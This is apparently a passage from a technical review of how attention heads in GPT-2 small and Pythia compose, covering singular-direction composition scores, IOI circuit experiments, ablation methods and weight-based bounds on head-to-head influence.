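The test also gives credit for finding labelled heads, whether or not the paired heads communicate. Even the Projection Kernel misses some known connections. Its 30 strongest key connections don't include the links from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of an inhibition head.

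The evidence for key-composition in induction circuits is better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* identified induction heads in several Pythia models by their attention patterns, then found that these heads had stronger key-composition with previous-token heads in earlier layers than other heads in the same layers did (p ≤ 0.0083 in every test). The score therefore contains information about this circuit, but a difference between groups doesn't show that any particular high-scoring pair communicates.

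### Scoring one direction at a time

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that pairs of heads known to interact in GPT-2 small didn't reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs. They got a clearer signal by splitting W_OV¹ into its singular components, each of which writes along one direction u_j with strength τ_j. For a single component, key-composition with the later head is

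‖W_QK² u_j‖ / ‖W_QK²‖.

Query-composition uses the transpose of W_QK². The strength τ_j cancels from a single component's score, so that score measures only how strongly the later head reads one direction. The whole head's squared score is the average of the squared component scores, weighted by τ_j², so it can hide a strong connection. If one of 64 equally strong components scores 0.3 and the rest score 0.036, the whole head scores only 0.052.

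Merullo et al. found components whose composition scores clearly stood out. In the inhibition head L8H6, component 2 (counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the head's average component for query-composition with the name mover L9H9. The duplicate-token head L3H0 had two such components for value-composition with inhibition heads. But no component stood out between the previous-token head L4H11 and the induction head L5H5, so the method did not detect the induction circuit, the best-known kind.

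Component scores could also miss the decisive path in the earlier example. If the shared direction is one of the earlier head's 64 singular directions, the component for that direction scores 0.125, more than three times the random baseline. If the shared direction is an even mixture of all 64, every component scores 0.016, so none stands out.

Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the components affected the model's behaviour. They set one singular value at a time to zero, rebuilt the head's weights and ran the model on IOI sentences. Their inhibition score is L9H9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14 per cent, but had little effect in L7H3. Keeping only the component with the highest composition score in each inhibition head lowered the inhibition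 score from 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the component with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04, so a head's largest component need not be the one that matters for a task.

They also replaced a head's entire output with a vector along one component. For L8H10, moving this vector in one direction made L9H9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving it in the opposite direction made L9H9 avoid the second. Vectors from random heads didn't have this effect. The component therefore carries a position in the sentence rather than a particular name, which its composition score alone could not have shown.

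Patching a subspace can change a model's behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the component values between pairs of sentences. This removed 97.5 per cent of the difference between the logits of the two names and switched the prediction in 35 per cent of cases. In earlier work, a direction optimised for the purpose removed 111.5 per cent of the difference and switched the prediction in 45.1 per cent of cases, so the directions taken from the weights came fairly close.

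The same model contains a real example of a high score with almost no effect on a task. Component 0 of L8H3 composes strongly with L9H9, yet removing it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Merullo's team found that, in web text where L8H3 was active, the head often attended to plausible continuations. They then built 84 sentence pairs and found that the head attended much more to "pork" at "eating" than at "drinking". Adding the head's output direction to the stream slightly increased L9H9's attention to such words on average, but the effect varied between examples. The connection may therefore serve a purpose that IOI sentences don't test.

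### Later work on singular directions

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used task data to choose the directions. They gave every singular direction in GPT-2 small an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, then trained these weights to preserve the model's predictions while switching off as many directions as possible. On IOI, a reduced model with about 9 per cent of the directions matched the full model's prediction in 77 per cent of cases, with an accuracy of 0.70 against the full model's 0.79. The selected directions preserved the model's predictions better than random directions or those with the largest singular values. On a number-comparison task, however, the reduced model matched the full model in only 33 per cent of cases. The authors acknowledge that they haven't established the causal role of each direction.

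Their decomposition also depends on GPT-2's arbitrary key biases, because they add the biases to each head's matrices before decomposing them. Equivalent models can therefore have different singular directions. Setting the key biases to zero first would remove this ambiguity from the query–key matrices.

A more basic question is why singular vectors, which are always perpendicular, should correspond to the model's features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied this in a small model that learned its features and one attention head together. The head had to attend when feature x was in the query token and feature y was in the key token. They prove that the trained W_QK then has rank one, and that its singular vectors point along

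S_X^(-1) x and S_Y^(-1) y,

where S_X is the sum of f f^T over all features f that can occur in the query token, and S_Y is the same sum for the key token. If the features are spread evenly over all directions, S_X and S_Y are multiples of the identity and the alignment is exact. Otherwise, the singular vectors tilt away from features that overlap with x and y.

In a run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to match 20 pairs of features. Training made the features it used nearly perpendicular, and all of them aligned with singular vectors. Nobody can observe the true features in GPT-2 and Pythia directly, so Franco and colleagues tested whether a few singular directions account for most of an attention score, as they should if features align with singular vectors. The results were consistent with alignment, so singular vectors are reasonable candidates for features, but researchers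 still have to check each candidate against the model's activations.

### Adding evidence from inputs

A composition score supports the claim that a later head *can* read what an earlier head writes. Stronger claims need other evidence:

| Claim | Evidence to add |
|---|---|
| The earlier head sends a signal along this path | Stream vectors and attention patterns recorded on real text |
| The later head's attention depends on the signal | Changing the signal in its queries or keys only |
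| The model's predictions depend on the path | Measuring the logits after the same change |
| This path matters more than others | Making the same change to comparable paths |

For the first claim, we can combine the weights with recorded vectors. Let P = W_QK² W_OV¹, and let S be the average of x x^T over stream vectors from real text. For independently drawn query and source vectors, the path's root-mean-square contribution to the attention score is

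√tr(S P S P^T).

In the example of the unused path, the root-mean-square contribution is zero. If we subtract the mean from the source vectors first, a contribution that is the same at every position also drops out. But averaging can still obscure a rare signal. If the decisive path adds 80 to the score for one pair of vectors in 10,000 and nothing for the rest, the root mean square is only 0.8. We should therefore look at the largest contributions too.

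*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses individual inputs instead. For each connection claimed in the IOI circuit, it starts at the later head, divides the credit for that head's behaviour among earlier heads, and ranks those heads separately for queries, keys and values. It repeats this on 100 prompts to show how consistently a known connection appears.

Attention patterns can't replace interventions either. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) finds that the type of attention pattern that carries the causal signal for IOI differs between models of about a billion parameters. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) tests whether a proposed group of heads matters by removing it and comparing the damage on each example with the damage from removing five matched random groups. The same comparison would work for groups chosen using composition scores.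 But a small effect doesn't prove that a path is unused, because other heads may compensate, as GPT-2 small's backup name-mover heads do when the main ones are missing.

Testing paths one at a time can also miss many weak paths that matter together. The fixed-pattern method that Elhage and colleagues used for value-composition, their term-importance ablation, checks for this as follows:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
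2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream instead. The loss now reflects only the direct path from the token vectors to the logits.
3. Run it again with the patterns fixed. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. The loss now includes paths through one head.
4. Repeat. Each further run includes paths through one more head.

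The method works because in step 2 every head reads only token vectors, so the saved outputs contain no contribution from other heads. In step 3, the second-layer heads read first-layer outputs for the first time, and the results reach the logits in the next run. The drop in loss between those runs is the combined value of all paths through two heads. This drop was small in the two-layer model, which agreed with the low value-composition scores.

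The ablation does not measure the other kinds of composition, because the fixed attention patterns already contain their effects. In an induction circuit, the previous-token head affects where the induction head attends. The fixed patterns preserve this effect even in runs that omit the previous-token head's output, so the ablation would not measure it. Elhage and colleagues note that variants of the ablation could isolate query- or key-composition. One could, for example, compute the second-layer keys without any first-layer outputs, leave the queries and values intact, and measure how much the loss rises.

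### What weights can show that prompts cannot

Experiments on inputs show only what a model does on the chosen prompts, and a path that had no effect there may matter on others. A weight-based measure covers every pair of heads without anyone having to guess which text activates them. For example, L8H3's connection to the name mover had gone unnoticed in studies of IOI.

L4H7 in GPT-2 small is another example. Yamagiwa and colleagues noticed that it had a high Projection Kernel with unusually many other heads, so they suspected that it reads and passes on information at its own position. Its attention patterns confirmed that it mostly attends to the current token. Its contribution is still unclear, because information at a position also stays in the residual stream without any head acting on it.

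Weights can also rule out an effect for all inputs, which no set of prompts can do. If the folded product W_QK² W_OV¹ is zero, the earlier head can't influence the later head's keys directly, whatever the text. If the product is merely small, its largest singular value σ gives a limit. In GPT-2 small, the vectors that both heads read have length √768 after normalisation, so apart from biases the direct path can add at most

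768σ / (8s) = 96σ/s

to an attention score, where s is the standard deviation by which the later LayerNorm divides. With σ = 0.001 and s at least 1, that is less than 0.1. In the example of the decisive path, σ is 1, so the limit is 96/s and leaves room for the effect of 10, even though the composition score is below the random baseline. A claim that two heads do not communicate directly should therefore rest on this limit, not on a low composition score.
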